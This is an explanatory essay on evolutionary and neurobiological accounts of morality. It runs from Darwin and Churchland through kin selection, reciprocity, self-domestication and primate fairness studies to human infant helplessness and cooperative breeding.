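# Moral behaviour as social instinct and learned self-control: evolutionary and neurobiological accounts

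## The claim that morality rests on social instinct and learned restraint

A family of theories, from Charles Darwin's to the philosopher Patricia Churchland's, explains moral behaviour as the product of social motives that people inherit and of rules and restraint that they learn from those around them. The social motives probably began with the care of helpless young. Such a theory has to explain cases like this one. A four-year-old grabs a toy that another child is playing with, and the other child cries. After a minute the first child looks uneasy, stops playing and hands the toy back.

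When a child in a nursery snatches a toy, feels guilty as the other child cries, and gives it back, at least four things need explaining. The child must care to some degree that the other is crying. It must also know a norm, a shared standard of permitted and forbidden behaviour that the members of a group follow and enforce, which in this case forbids snatching. Giving the toy back takes self-control if the child still wants it. The fourth is guilt, which is puzzling because it arose only after the child had got what it wanted. Psychologists call the return of the toy prosocial, meaning that it benefits someone else whatever the motive. The act alone therefore doesn't show whether the child cared, felt guilty, or had noticed a parent in the doorway.

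### Darwin's argument

Darwin (1871) claimed in *The Descent of Man* that any animal with well-marked social instincts would "inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect had developed about as far as ours. A social instinct here means an inherited disposition to want company, to care for certain others and to value their approval. Darwin argued in four steps that such instincts lead to conscience.

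Darwin's account starts with animals that enjoy each other's company. Horses, dogs and sheep are miserable when separated from their companions, and monkeys pick parasites off one another. His favourite story of this sort came from the naturalist Alfred Brehm, who described a large male baboon that came back down a mountain, in front of a pack of dogs, to fetch a young one stranded on a rock. Darwin thought that pleasure in company was probably an extension of the affection between parents and young. In the second edition of *The Descent of Man* (1874), he added that the young of social species stay with their parents for a long time. From the start, these feelings extend only to the animal's own group, never to the whole species.

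Darwin's next step concerns memory. A creature with a highly developed mind can't help replaying what it has done, and whenever it recalls a social instinct giving way to some other impulse, it feels the dissatisfaction that follows any thwarted instinct. Language then lets the members of a community tell one another what they expect, and common opinion becomes a guide to conduct. Praise and blame move us only because we sympathise with the people who give them, and in the 1874 text he calls sympathy the "foundation-stone" of the social instinct. Finally, habit strengthens both the social impulses and obedience to the community's wishes.

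Darwin said the whole question of the moral sense depends on why anyone should feel that they ought to have obeyed one instinct rather than another. He rejected the explanation that the social instincts are stronger, because they are not ordinarily stronger than hunger, lust, vengeance or self-preservation. At the moment of action, people follow the stronger impulse, usually at someone else's expense.

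Darwin argues that the social instincts differ from other desires because they last. Hunger goes away when you eat, and the feeling is then hard, perhaps impossible, to recall at full strength. Sympathy and good will towards one's fellows are always active to some degree. A person looking back therefore compares the faded memory of a desire with an instinct they still feel. The desire they acted on now seems weaker than the instinct it overrode, and this hurts. Darwin calls this hurt conscience, which "looks backwards and judges past actions". We call it regret if it is weak and remorse if it is severe.

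Darwin's example is swallows and house-martins, which often desert their last broods late in autumn, leaving the nestlings to die. While a mother is feeding her chicks or sitting on them, her maternal instinct is probably stronger than her urge to migrate. But that urge lasts all day, and at some moment when the chicks are out of sight, she leaves. The urge stops when her journey ends. If she were mentally able to keep picturing her young dying of cold and hunger, he wrote, she would feel an "agony of remorse".

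Darwin's theory treats selfish desires as brief, but he conceded that the wish for another person's property is about as persistent as any desire. He answered that the satisfaction of having the thing is usually weaker than the desire for it was, so many thieves wonder afterwards why they stole. On this account, a four-year-old who takes another child's toy loses interest in it while the other child is still crying.

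A person who has felt this resolves to act differently, and with enough practice the struggle disappears. The man is still hungry, but he no longer thinks of stealing food. Darwin suspected that parents could pass such a habit of self-command to their children by inheritance, an idea geneticists later abandoned. In Darwin's account, the word "ought" expresses little more than awareness of a persistent instinct that one can disobey. He said, in almost the same sense, that hounds ought to hunt.

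Darwin also argued that a person will feel no keen regret if the selfish desire still feels as strong in memory as the social instinct, only discomfort at the thought of what others would say. A person who also lacks sympathy will not feel even that discomfort. Darwin called such a person "essentially a bad man", restrained only by fear of punishment and long-run self-interest.

Because public opinion supplies so much of the content of conscience, people can feel morally bound by almost any rule. Darwin guessed that a Hindu would feel worse remorse after eating unclean food than after a theft, and he noted that people can still feel burning shame years after a trifling breach of etiquette. In his extreme case, humans reared under the same conditions as hive-bees would still have a conscience, but unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill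 their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere.

Darwin disagreed with some eminent contemporaries about the origin of moral feelings. Branemrys' *Darwin Against Utilitarians* (2009) reprints the footnote in which he hesitantly differed from John Stuart Mill, who believed that people acquire their moral feelings, and from the psychologist Alexander Bain, who thought each individual acquires a moral sense during life. Darwin found that "extremely improbable" on any general theory of evolution, because other animals have social feelings by instinct and he saw no reason why humans should not. His son William read Mill for him and reported, in a letter of about April 1871 held by the Darwin Correspondence Project, that Mill seemed to treat human social feeling as a product of association that depended largely on intellect.

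### Churchland's hypothesis

Churchland, who trained as a philosopher and then learned neuroanatomy, keeps Darwin's outline and tries to identify the brain mechanisms behind moral behaviour. The Gifford Archives summarise the thesis of her book *Braintrust* (2011) as "morality originates in the neurobiology of attachment and bonding". Attachment here means a lasting bond to a particular individual. In *Conscience*, Churchland (2019) combines David Hume's view that people are born socially sensitive with the insistence of Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, that moral philosophers should know some evolutionary biology.

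In *The Neurobiological Platform for Moral Values*, Churchland (2015) describes the four parts of her hypothesis as interlocking brain processes: caring, learning local social practices, recognising what others feel and intend, and solving problems in a social setting.

The explanation begins with caring. Every animal has circuits for looking after itself. In *Morality and the Mammalian Brain*, Churchland (2010) wrote that evolution adapted this circuitry in mammals so that "me" became "me and mine", with the signalling molecule oxytocin playing a central role. In some species, care extends further, to kin, mates, friends or even strangers.

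Caring about others leaves much of moral behaviour to be learned. Children pick up their group's practices through reward and punishment, imitation, trial and error, and analogy with cases they already know. The pleasure of approval and the pain of exclusion guide this learning. The ability to recognise other people's goals and feelings lets a child see, for example, that another child is crying over a toy. When considerations conflict, people also have to solve problems. In the autobiographical essay *Patricia Smith Churchland*, Churchland (2024) describes a moral decision as the brain settling on a tolerable solution under many constraints at once, including immediate desires, habits, reputation and the expectations of others. A rule such as "don't lie" is one more constraint and has no automatic priority.

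This last part is the least worked out, as she admits. In *The Nature of Moral Motivation* (2019) she writes, "I don't know what reasoning is", and says that nobody understands well how the reward system and knowledge of norms combine so that a person knows to lie in one situation and not in another. She is more confident that the human brain has no special structure for morality and that other mammals have the same parts. In her view, the four capacities are probably more developed in people because the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, has expanded.

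*Book Excerpt from Conscience*, part of the book's introduction printed in *The Scientist*, contains Patricia Churchland's best-known summary, that "attachment begets caring, and caring begets morality". She prefaces it with "to simplify", and it leaves out three of the four processes. A four-year-old could not learn from caring alone that snatching a toy is forbidden but taking one from the shelf is fine.

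Churchland's definition of conscience also includes learning. The sociologist Nicholas Christakis, reviewing her book for *Nature* in 2019, reports that she defines conscience as feelings that urge us in a general direction, combined with judgement that shapes those urges into action. The judgement typically reflects "some standard of a group to which the individual feels attached". Conscience is thus the felt judgement that one's own act is right or wrong, together with its influence on behaviour. Darwin emphasised looking back at what one has done, but Churchland's definition applies equally to feelings before an act, such as hesitation with a hand already on a toy.

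Consciences should disagree if the standard comes from a group and individuals differ in temperament and experience. In a passage of *Conscience* quoted in Wheat & Tares' *You, Your Conscience, and the Light of Christ* (2019), Churchland warns that conscientious people often do differ over what conscience requires, "even if we are siblings or neighbors or mates".

Churchland is also readier than Darwin to find conscience in animals. Darwin thought dogs had something very like a conscience, but he reserved the term "moral being" for a creature that can compare its past and future actions and approve or disapprove of them, and he saw no reason to think any animal other than humans could. In an interview for Undark's *On Neuroscience and Morality*, Churchland sides with the primatologist Frans de Waal. A dog caught misbehaving lowers its head, tucks in its tail and skulks off, and she takes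 this as a sign that it feels a kind of guilt.

### The rival views

The oldest competing view is that morality comes from reason. Immanuel Kant thought that reason yields moral rules binding on everyone without exception. Churchland groups the utilitarians with him because, as she reads them, they also claimed to have found one fundamental rule by thinking, which was to produce the greatest happiness of the greatest number. The philosopher Thomas Nagel holds a more recent version. According to The Agonist (2019), he thinks moral reflection is autonomous, meaning that it follows its own standards and evolved tendencies do not significantly shape them. Churchland said she was "incredulous" and took him to mean that pure reason can deduce exceptionless principles. Autonomy is a weaker claim, because moral reflection could follow standards that no instinct supplies, as mathematicians do, and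 still arrive at rules that have exceptions.

Some cognitive scientists, including John Mikhail and Marc Hauser, model moral judgement on Noam Chomsky's linguistics. Chomsky argued that children learn to speak so quickly, from such patchy evidence, that they must be born with principles of grammar. On this view, people are also born with unconscious principles for sorting acts into permitted and forbidden, such as one that treats harm used as a means as worse than harm foreseen as a side effect. Upbringing adjusts the details. Caring and the wish for approval might still get people to behave well, but their moral judgements would come from the inborn principles.

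In *Our Inner Ape* (2005), de Waal coined the name "veneer theory" for a view he rejected, that morality is a thin cultural cover over a selfish and brutish nature. He blamed Thomas Hobbes, who had people agree to live together by contract, and Darwin's ally Thomas Henry Huxley, who had humans choose to be moral against their nature. De Waal compared Huxley's idea to piranhas deciding to turn vegetarian. Churchland adds Richard Dawkins, whom she reads as saying in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that we are born selfish and learn altruism only under pressure. According to veneer theory, the four-year-old returns the toy only because adults have drilled the child to do so. Some critics think de Waal set up a false choice, since a learned cover and inherited sympathy could exist together. Darwin and Churchland both give learning a large role, but they disagree with veneer theorists about whether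 training can build on social motives as well as fear and self-interest.

### Two senses of "why", and a separate question

An ultimate explanation covers why natural selection favoured a trait, and a proximate one covers how the trait works in a living individual. The two are easily confused in talk of selfish genes and kind parents. *The Descent of Man* gives both on a single page. The proximate explanation is that animals stay together because they enjoy company and feel uncomfortable alone. The ultimate one is that the enjoyment spread because the animals that felt it most escaped dangers that killed loners. Darwin compared this enjoyment to hunger, which evolved to make animals eat, though an animal can be hungry without thinking about survival. He also doubted that instinctive behaviour always depends on pleasure. A caged squirrel that pats nuts it cannot eat, as if to bury them, hardly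 seems to be seeking pleasure or avoiding pain. Similarly, selection might have favoured children who feel uneasy after snatching because such children kept their allies, but the four-year-old could still be upset only about the crying.

Neither kind of explanation shows that snatching is wrong, because explaining moral behaviour does not justify moral claims. RealClearBooks' *Is Morality Hard-Wired Into Our Brains?* (2019), a review of *Conscience*, criticises the book for giving little credence to the work of justifying such claims. It says philosophers could reply that they want to know how people should behave, rather than how they do.

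Churchland grants much of this. On Sean Carroll's podcast *Mindscape* in 2019, she denied that brain science can show utilitarianism to be the right theory, and said that a scientist's opinion on whether to log old forests counts for no more than anyone else's. She argued that biology does rule some things out. A rule that parents must boil and eat their firstborn, for example, would fail because people could not bring themselves to obey it. She goes further in a passage from the final chapter of *Braintrust*, quoted by Butterflies and Wheels, where she says that facts about human needs and human nature entail that "some social practices are better than others". Because "better" is a value judgement, this inference raises the old problem of deriving an "ought" from an "is".

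Darwin also moved from explaining morality to proposing what to value. He argued that the social instincts developed for the general good of the community, and suggested taking that good as the test of morality. He defined it as rearing the greatest possible number of individuals in full vigour and health. This test does not follow from the history of the instincts. Readers objected to his example of bees with human minds, who would feel a duty to kill their brothers. Frances Power Cobbe wrote in 1872 that general acceptance of his theory would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind". Henry Sidgwick thought that a superior bee would look for "a milder solution" than killing. In the second edition Darwin replied to Cobbe that the bees' instincts had served their community, and to Sidgwick that humans facing the same problem had often resorted to killing infant girls. Both replies describe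 what such creatures feel and do, but neither gives a bee with a human mind a reason to kill or spare her brother once she has learned where her sense of duty came from.

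## How natural selection can favour helping others

Darwin thought that animals came to enjoy company because loners got killed. This explains herding, since an animal that joins a herd lowers its own risk of being eaten and the others benefit by accident. It doesn't explain help that leaves the helper worse off. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call warns its group but draws the predator's attention to itself. A monkey that keeps quiet hears everyone else's warnings and runs less risk, so it should leave more offspring, and the calling should die out. Darwin saw the same problem in humans. He wrote that a man ready to sacrifice his life for his comrades "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature".

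Biologists call a behaviour altruistic if it lowers the helper's expected number of offspring by an amount c and raises another individual's by an amount b. The definition doesn't depend on motives. It includes the behaviour of sterile worker ants, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* points out, even though the ants presumably have no intentions.

Suppose b is 3 and c is 1. Two animals that help each other gain 2 each. An animal that accepts help and gives none gains 3, one that gives help and gets none loses 1, and two that never help get nothing. If the animals meet at random, helpers and non-helpers receive help equally often, so helpers always average 1 less than non-helpers. Selection then removes helping, even though every animal would do better in a population of helpers.

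Helping can spread only if helpers receive more help than non-helpers. If a helper loses 1 unit (c) by helping and the recipient gains 3 (b), a helper's average gain is 3 times its chance of meeting another helper, minus 1, while a non-helper's is 3 times its own chance of meeting a helper. Helping therefore spreads if a helper's chance minus a non-helper's is greater than c/b, which here is one third. The same fraction recurs below because kinship, repeated meetings and gossip can all direct help towards helpers.

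### Relatives and repeated meetings

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that selection can favour helping relatives if rb > c, a condition now known as Hamilton's rule. Here b is the benefit to the recipient and c the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring, and r is relatedness, the probability that the two share a given gene because both inherited it from the same ancestor. For full siblings r is 1/2, so a gene that leads its carrier to give up one offspring so that a sibling can have three more will spread, because the return of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 exceeds the cost of 1. For first cousins r is 1/8, so the same help would return only 0.375 and selection would remove the gene. A gene for helping first cousins can spread only if the benefit is more than eight times the cost.

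Animals don't need to recognise their relatives for kin selection to favour helping. Birds that feed whatever chick is in their nest will usually be feeding their own, although cuckoos exploit this habit by laying eggs in other birds' nests. Field observations support kin selection. Birds that help others raise young mostly help relatives, and Japanese macaques defend close kin from attack more readily than they defend others. But kin selection cannot explain help for strangers, and human cooperation extends well beyond kin, as *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* notes.

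Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that helping a non-relative can benefit the helper if the recipient later returns the favour. Suppose that help adds b to the recipient's fitness and takes c from the helper's. If w is the chance after each meeting that the same two animals will meet again, they meet 1/(1 − w) times on average. If both play tit-for-tat, helping at the first meeting and then copying the partner's previous move, each gains b − c per meeting, or (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. A cheat, which never helps, gains b from its first meeting with a tit-for-tat player and nothing afterwards. Cheats therefore cannot spread among tit-for-tat players if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, that is, if w > c/b.

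With the same numbers as before, the chance of meeting again must exceed one third. If it is one half, the partners meet twice on average and gain 4 each, which is more than the cheat's 3. If it is one quarter, they gain only about 2.7 each, so cheating does better.

Reciprocity has trouble getting started, because a lone tit-for-tat player among cheats does each of them a first favour and gets nothing back. Even between two willing partners, one accidental refusal can set off a long run of retaliation, so players that sometimes forgive a refusal do better. The animals must also be able to recognise one another and remember how each behaved. There are rather few clear cases in species other than ours. The best known is the vampire bat, which can starve after a couple of nights without blood. Bats that have fed regurgitate blood for hungry companions, and they are more likely to do so for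 a bat that recently fed them.

### Reputation, punishment and competing groups

People also help strangers they will never meet again. Reputation can sustain this if third parties hear about the help and are more willing to help the helper later. In the simplest models the condition is q > c/b, where q is the chance of knowing the other person's reputation, so q must again exceed one third. Much also depends on how onlookers judge a refusal. If they held every refusal against a person, refusing to help a cheat would damage one's own reputation. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) describes an evolutionary model in which selection led to a rule that avoids this problem. Under this rule, people earn a good reputation by helping those with a good reputation or refusing those with a bad one, and a bad reputation by doing the reverse. Such models assume that information about people's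 behaviour spreads and is mostly accurate. A good reputation brings little benefit among a crowd of strangers or where gossip is unreliable.

Reputation matters more when people can choose their partners. A hunter who shares fairly gets invited again, while a stingy one may have to hunt alone. Generosity then benefits the hunter if the extra partnerships are worth more than the food given away. This works only if people can tell who is generous and have someone else to turn to, so partner choice offers little protection to a person who depends on one powerful patron.

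Punishment can deter cheating. If refusing to help saves 1 unit but brings a one-in-four risk of a punishment that takes away 8, the expected loss is 2, so helping is the better option. But punishing takes effort and risks retaliation, so everyone would prefer to leave it to somebody else, and punishing then needs explaining just as helping did. Modellers usually solve this problem by adding another mechanism, such as a good reputation for those who punish. Punishment can also keep almost any rule in place, useful or not, which fits Darwin's observation that people burn with shame over breaches of etiquette.

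Darwin explained helping by competition between tribes. He argued that a tribe whose members were always ready to help one another would defeat most others, and so its qualities would spread. But selfish members of a helpful tribe benefit from its victories without helping to win them, so they out-reproduce their neighbours within the tribe. Individuals also breed and die much faster than tribes do. In a simple model where groups split when they reach a maximum size n, and each split eliminates another of the m groups, helping spreads if b/c > 1 + n/m. With our ratio of 3, groups of up to 50 would need more than 25 groups in competition. Migration makes it harder for helping to spread because it mixes the groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, newer models of group selection are mathematically equivalent to kin selection in most if not all cases. Both kinds of model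 require helpers to be grouped with other helpers.

Supporters of cultural group selection think learning makes competition between groups more powerful. Children and newcomers pick up local customs, so two groups can keep different norms even if their members intermarry. A group whose norms produce more cooperation may then outgrow or conquer its neighbours, or they may copy it. For this to happen, norms must differ more between groups than within them, and the more cooperative groups must expand. The process fails if migrants keep their old customs, or if people copy a harmful practice because the powerful follow it. It also does not explain why people would be kind to outsiders.

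### From helping to morality

Ants satisfy Hamilton's rule without having a conscience, so these models leave much of morality unexplained. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm tried to explain why humans restrain themselves even when they are strong enough to take what they want. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (Wrangham, 2021) describes his proposal that alliances of bullied males began to kill the domineering males in their own groups in the middle Pleistocene, several hundred thousand years ago. These alliances could also kill anyone else, including a thief or someone who never shared. A bad reputation therefore became dangerous, and over many generations selection favoured people who controlled themselves and followed the rules. Wrangham compares good behaviour, on this account, to a tax that people impose on themselves for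 protection.

Boehm could point to recent hunter-gatherers, among whom men typically have no alpha male over them, and to the use of execution in every kind of society. Early humans also hunted large animals, so they had the skill to kill one another. But Richard Wrangham, a primatologist sympathetic to Boehm's idea, says that nobody knows how often executions happened in the Pleistocene. He adds that nobody seems to have formally modelled when subordinates gain by killing a leader who may also be useful to them.

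Wrangham also asks why the same thing didn't happen to chimpanzees, which sometimes gang up and kill members of their own group. Boehm had suggested that moral outrage made human groups better at killing, but outrage can't have started the process if the killing produced morality. New weapons are also a poor explanation, because Wrangham places the start of the change at around 300,000 years ago, while sophisticated spears existed 400,000 years ago and arrows appeared only about 60,000 to 70,000 years ago. He proposes instead that language made the difference. People who can talk can agree on a victim, plan an ambush and kill with little danger to themselves. If he is right, this low risk would help explain why anyone took on the job of punishing others.

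Wrangham thinks that humans domesticated themselves, meaning that selection reduced our tendency to lash out when provoked or threatened, and he bases his date for this on bones. *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* (Kimbrough, Myers and Robson, 2021) lists the bodily changes that supporters cite, which include lighter bodies, shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller differences between the sexes. Domestic animals often differ from their wild relatives in similar ways. Bonobos also differ from chimpanzees in these ways, and are much less aggressive.

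The bonobo comparison supports self-domestication but weakens the case for executions as its cause. Wrangham himself suggests that female bonobos brought it about by banding together against aggressive males and choosing gentler mates. Either cause could leave the same changes in the bones. An earlier review, *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (Wrangham, 2019), compared nine explanations for the human case, including cultural group selection and female mate choice. Explaining a mild temper also doesn't explain a conscience. A man who behaves well because he fears his neighbours will kill him is still what Darwin called "essentially a bad man". Guilt may have evolved because it stops people before they take a risk they have misjudged, but skeletal evidence cannot show whether it did.

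The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that early humans came to depend on partners to get enough food, so each had a stake in the other's welfare. The condition for helping is similar to Hamilton's. If a fraction s of my partner's benefit comes back to me, because I need that partner tomorrow, I gain overall by helping when sb > c. With our numbers, s must be more than one third. People who chose their partners would avoid the lazy and the greedy. Tomasello argues that they also came to see a partner as equally deserving, and he calls this cooperative way of thinking "the ultimate source of the human sense of 'ought'". Norms binding the whole group came later, through culture. Shared care of children is another proposed source of people's dependence on one another.

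Tomasello relies largely on experiments comparing young children with living apes. These are easier to check than an account of Pleistocene killings, but they show how humans and apes differ today and leave open which pressures made them differ. Another difficulty, which Hufendiek (2025) raises in *Questioning origins*, is that calling one step in this history the source of "ought" is partly a judgement about what matters in morality. Tomasello's choice gives priority to equal respect, and Churchland's to care. The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks that morality proper began as a remedy for failures of altruism, since people favour those closest to them. On Hufendiek's reading, Kitcher and Churchland could agree about everything that happened and still disagree about when morality began.

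### What monkeys and apes do

If morality grew out of older social instincts, other primates should have some of its ingredients. Frans de Waal spent decades looking for them. One of his best-known observations is that after a fight between chimpanzees, a bystander often embraces or grooms the loser. Researchers test for this consolation by comparing the minutes after a fight with a matched period when the same animal has not been fighting. This establishes that the fight prompts the contact. The motive is less certain, because a bystander might also be calming an upset animal that could attack it next.

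De Waal also studied food sharing in capuchin monkeys. He put two monkeys on opposite sides of a mesh partition and fed them in turn, so that the one without food could take pieces the other left within reach. Capuchins tend to share in return, and *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing* reports that later teams have consistently found the same. It is much less clear whether they respond to need, because seeing that a partner has already eaten makes little or no reliable difference to how much a capuchin shares with it. A monkey could reciprocate without considering whether its partner is hungry.

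In the most famous of these experiments, on fairness, Brosnan and de Waal (2003), in *Monkeys reject unequal pay*, trained capuchins to hand back a token in exchange for food. They tested five females in pairs, and Emory University (2003) described four tests, each with two sessions of 25 trials. When both monkeys got cucumber, they completed 95 per cent of exchanges, according to Arab News' *Monkeys Know Life Isn’t Fair, and It’s Not Just Sour Grapes*. The figure fell to 60 per cent when the partner got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, and to 20 per cent when the partner got the grape for doing nothing. Some monkeys also threw the cucumber away.

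A monkey that refuses cucumber when it can see a grape may be protesting against unfairness, or it may simply have lost interest in cucumber. To test the second explanation, the researcher put the grape into an empty cage, and the monkeys refused more often then too.

For *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) requested the raw data from 30 eligible studies and ended up with 23, covering 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. In each study, an animal could accept or refuse a reward while a partner got better food or did easier work. If animals object to inequity, they should refuse more often when a partner gets the better food than when an experimenter only shows it to them.

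Across all species, the odds of a refusal were about 1.3 times as high when the partner did better, but the 95 per cent interval ran from just under 1 to 1.7, so chance could account for the difference. The presence of better food, whoever got it, raised the odds by about two thirds. When Ritov and colleagues compared only trials in which better food was visible, the partner doing better had no detectable effect, with an estimate of almost exactly zero.

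That is strong evidence against reading the 2003 result as a sense of fairness that cooperative animals generally share, but weaker evidence about any one species. The capuchin data came from 43 monkeys and are consistent with anything from a modest drop in refusals to more than double the odds of refusing. The analysis also left out the dog experiments because they measured reactions to inequity differently, though many of them reported such a reaction.

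A later study leaves open whether bonobos object to unequal rewards. In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) found that six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo refused more often when a partner got better food. The better food stayed in view throughout, so seeing it can't explain the difference. In a second experiment, a machine sometimes handed out the food instead of a person, to test whether the bonobos were just disappointed in the human. Such disappointment didn't explain the refusals, but the pattern only partly matched what an objection to inequity would predict. Refusals were also rare (57 in 1,138 trials of the first experiment), and six animals from one zoo are too small a sample for firm conclusions.

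Even a clear result would show only that an animal minds getting less than its neighbour. In every culture that researchers have studied, some children as young as four will also give up a reward to avoid getting less than another child. A norm of fairness would also apply to the animal that gets more. So far the primate work supports de Waal's claims about sympathy better than his claims about fairness, and Wrangham draws the line between other animals and humans in roughly the same place.

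### Morality as a by-product

The geneticist Francisco Ayala (2010) doubted that natural selection ever favoured a moral sense directly. In *The Difference of Being Human*, he separates the capacity to judge acts right or wrong from the particular codes people judge by, which culture produces. The distinction is like that between the capacity for language and a particular language such as Spanish or Chinese. He argues that the moral capacity needs only three abilities: foreseeing the consequences of an act, valuing some outcomes above others and choosing between courses of action. Pulling a trigger, for example, is wrong only if you know that the bullet will hit someone and you could have chosen not to pull it.

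All three abilities come with high intelligence. Ayala thinks selection favoured intelligence because it helped our ancestors make and use tools, and that the moral sense came with it. Biologists call a trait an exaptation if it evolved for one reason, or as part of something else, and later took on a new use. Feathers, for example, probably kept animals warm before any of them flew. Ayala's main argument is that merely judging an act seems unlikely to affect how many children anyone has, since only behaviour does.

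But people choose partners and refuse help because of their moral judgements and, if Boehm is right, have killed because of them. Someone who couldn't tell what the neighbours would condemn would have been in danger. Ayala partly agrees, since he allows that a moral sense, once it existed, could have become an adaptation by making groups more cooperative, so the remaining disagreement is about how it began.

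Supporters of gene–culture coevolution think that the moral sense and moral codes developed together. In their view, early customs favoured people with slightly stronger moral emotions, who could then sustain more demanding customs, which in turn favoured still stronger emotions. Ayala objects that this should have produced a nearly universal morality, whereas moral codes vary enormously and change fast. His own comparison with language weakens this objection, because languages also vary and change fast, and that doesn't show that selection had no part in our ability to learn them.

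The more serious gap in Ayala's account is that none of his three conditions mentions caring about others, although his own definition of moral behaviour requires a person to consider others "in a sympathetic way". He presents Darwin as agreeing with him, but Darwin's argument depended on social instincts as well as intelligence. An intelligent animal without such instincts could foresee that an act would hurt another, compare the outcomes and still choose to do it. Ayala attributes human empathy to our intelligence, but he accepts that other animals, which lack that intelligence, seem to have early forms of empathy.

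## Helpless infants and shared child care

If concern for others does not simply come with intelligence, it must have another source. Darwin guessed that it came from the affection between parents and their young, and human young need a great deal of that affection. Unlike newborn apes, newborn humans cannot cling to their mothers. They cannot crawl either, and other people have to feed them for many years.

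Zoologists call young animals altricial if they are born undeveloped, like blind and naked rat pups, and precocial if they can see and move about soon after birth, like foals. A human baby has traits of both, with open eyes but little control of its limbs. The zoologist Adolf Portmann estimated that a human pregnancy would have to last 18 to 21 months for the baby to be as developed as a newborn chimpanzee. People usually support this estimate by comparing brain size at birth, which is less than 30 per cent of adult size in humans and about 40 per cent in chimpanzees.

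Children's long dependence on adults might matter for morality in two ways. Adults must be willing to look after a child who can do nothing for them in return, and the child must learn the moods and rules of the people it relies on for years.

### The birth canal or the mother's energy

The traditional explanation of early helplessness is the "obstetrical dilemma". Walking upright favoured a narrow pelvis, while larger brains needed a wide birth canal. Selection therefore favoured mothers who gave birth early, while the baby's head still fitted through.

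Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012), in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality*, pointed out that human pregnancy lasts 37 days longer than expected for a primate of our body weight, and that a newborn human's brain is 47 per cent larger than a newborn gorilla's. They also doubted that wider hips would make walking less efficient. Most studies find that women walk and run as economically as men, and measurements of 15 men and women showed that hip width does not predict how hard the hip muscles must work. A baby born with 40 per cent of its adult brain size would need a birth canal about 3 centimetres wider, which is within the range of women's pelvises today.

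Dunsworth and colleagues proposed instead that energy sets the limit, and that labour begins when the growing fetus needs more than the mother's body can supply.

Some researchers still defend the pelvic explanation. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* (2023) accepts that pregnancy is not cut short but counts the need to fit through the birth canal among several influences on its length. *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern* (2022) describes simulated births in australopithecines, upright walkers that lived before our own genus. The results suggest that their newborns already needed to have a smaller share of adult brain size than newborn apes have. In *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025) believe that the pelvis and the mother's energy supply can both act as limits together.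 They add that a mother's energy use peaks while she is breastfeeding, which makes it less clear that she has reached her maximum at nine months of pregnancy.

There may be less to explain than Portmann thought. Gómez-Robles, Nicolaou and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context*, compared 140 mammal species and found that human newborns' brains are a low percentage of adult size because adult human brains are so large, not because newborns' brains are unusually small. Using a timetable of brain development that holds across mammals, they estimated that a human fetus would reach the stage of a newborn great ape after 10.7 months, less than two months after the usual date of birth. Behaviour fits this estimate, as captive chimpanzees in their first month differ from human babies on only one of the 25 traits in a standard assessment,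 muscle tone.

Portmann thought that early birth was useful because it let babies start learning from the world sooner. Burkart and her co-authors object that, if so, premature babies should do even better, whereas large studies find that the earlier a baby is born, the lower its later IQ scores. This objection is weak, because even if selection had favoured birth at nine months for its benefits to learning, babies born before then would still do worse.

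Human children stand out more for how slowly they grow up than for their condition at birth. A child of six still depends on adults for food, and being born a month or two early cannot explain that.

### From warm blood to parental care

Churchland traces caring back to the evolution of warm-blooded animals, long before there were humans. A warm-blooded animal can stay active on a cold night, but it needs far more food than a lizard of the same weight. It therefore does better if it can learn where to find food and adjust when conditions change. But a brain that learns from experience cannot be fully wired at birth, so the more an animal relies on learning, the less its young can do when they are born. They then need somebody to feed, warm and guard them.

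Kin selection favours parents who care for their helpless infants, but parents also need a motive. Churchland thinks this motive arose when the circuits for self-care extended to offspring, so that a pup's distress troubles its mother much as her own would. This involved changes to the older system for pain. She thinks more elaborate versions of these changes let an animal judge and predict what others will feel.

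The step from learning to helplessness is the weakest in the argument. Rats are born far more helpless than humans and grow up in a few weeks, while whales and dolphins, which have large brains, can swim from birth. Gómez-Robles and colleagues note that the available evidence does not link mammals' state at birth to their social behaviour. Churchland's conclusion about mothers can still hold without this step. Even a foal that stands within hours of birth needs milk, so every mammal needs a mother disposed to provide it.

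The argument also applies to too many species to explain what is special about humans. A chimpanzee mother is in contact with her infant almost constantly for its first six months, yet chimpanzees are not known for kindness to strangers. Churchland needs to explain why caring spread so much further in humans.

### Mothers who needed help

The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argues in the magazine Natural History that our ancestors became cooperative breeders, meaning that group members other than the parents helped to care for the young and feed them. Biologists call this alloparental care. About 9 per cent of bird species and perhaps 3 per cent of mammals breed cooperatively, but no other living ape does. A wild ape mother refuses to let others hold her baby, even when they are eager to, whereas mothers in every hunter-gatherer society on record let others hold their newborns.

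Hrdy thinks food brought about the change, roughly 1.8 million years ago. As Africa became drier, our ancestors relied more on game, which was unpredictable, and on tubers buried under hard earth. A weaned child could not dig up a deep tuber, so it depended on adults for years. Women past childbearing could dig for their grandchildren. A mother with help could wean her baby sooner and have another, and her children were more likely to live. In traditional societies, where 40 per cent or more of people often die before they mature, a grandmother or older sibling can in some circumstances halve a child's risk of death. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2017) reports that people other than the mother now provide, on average across many cultures, about half of all child care after early infancy.

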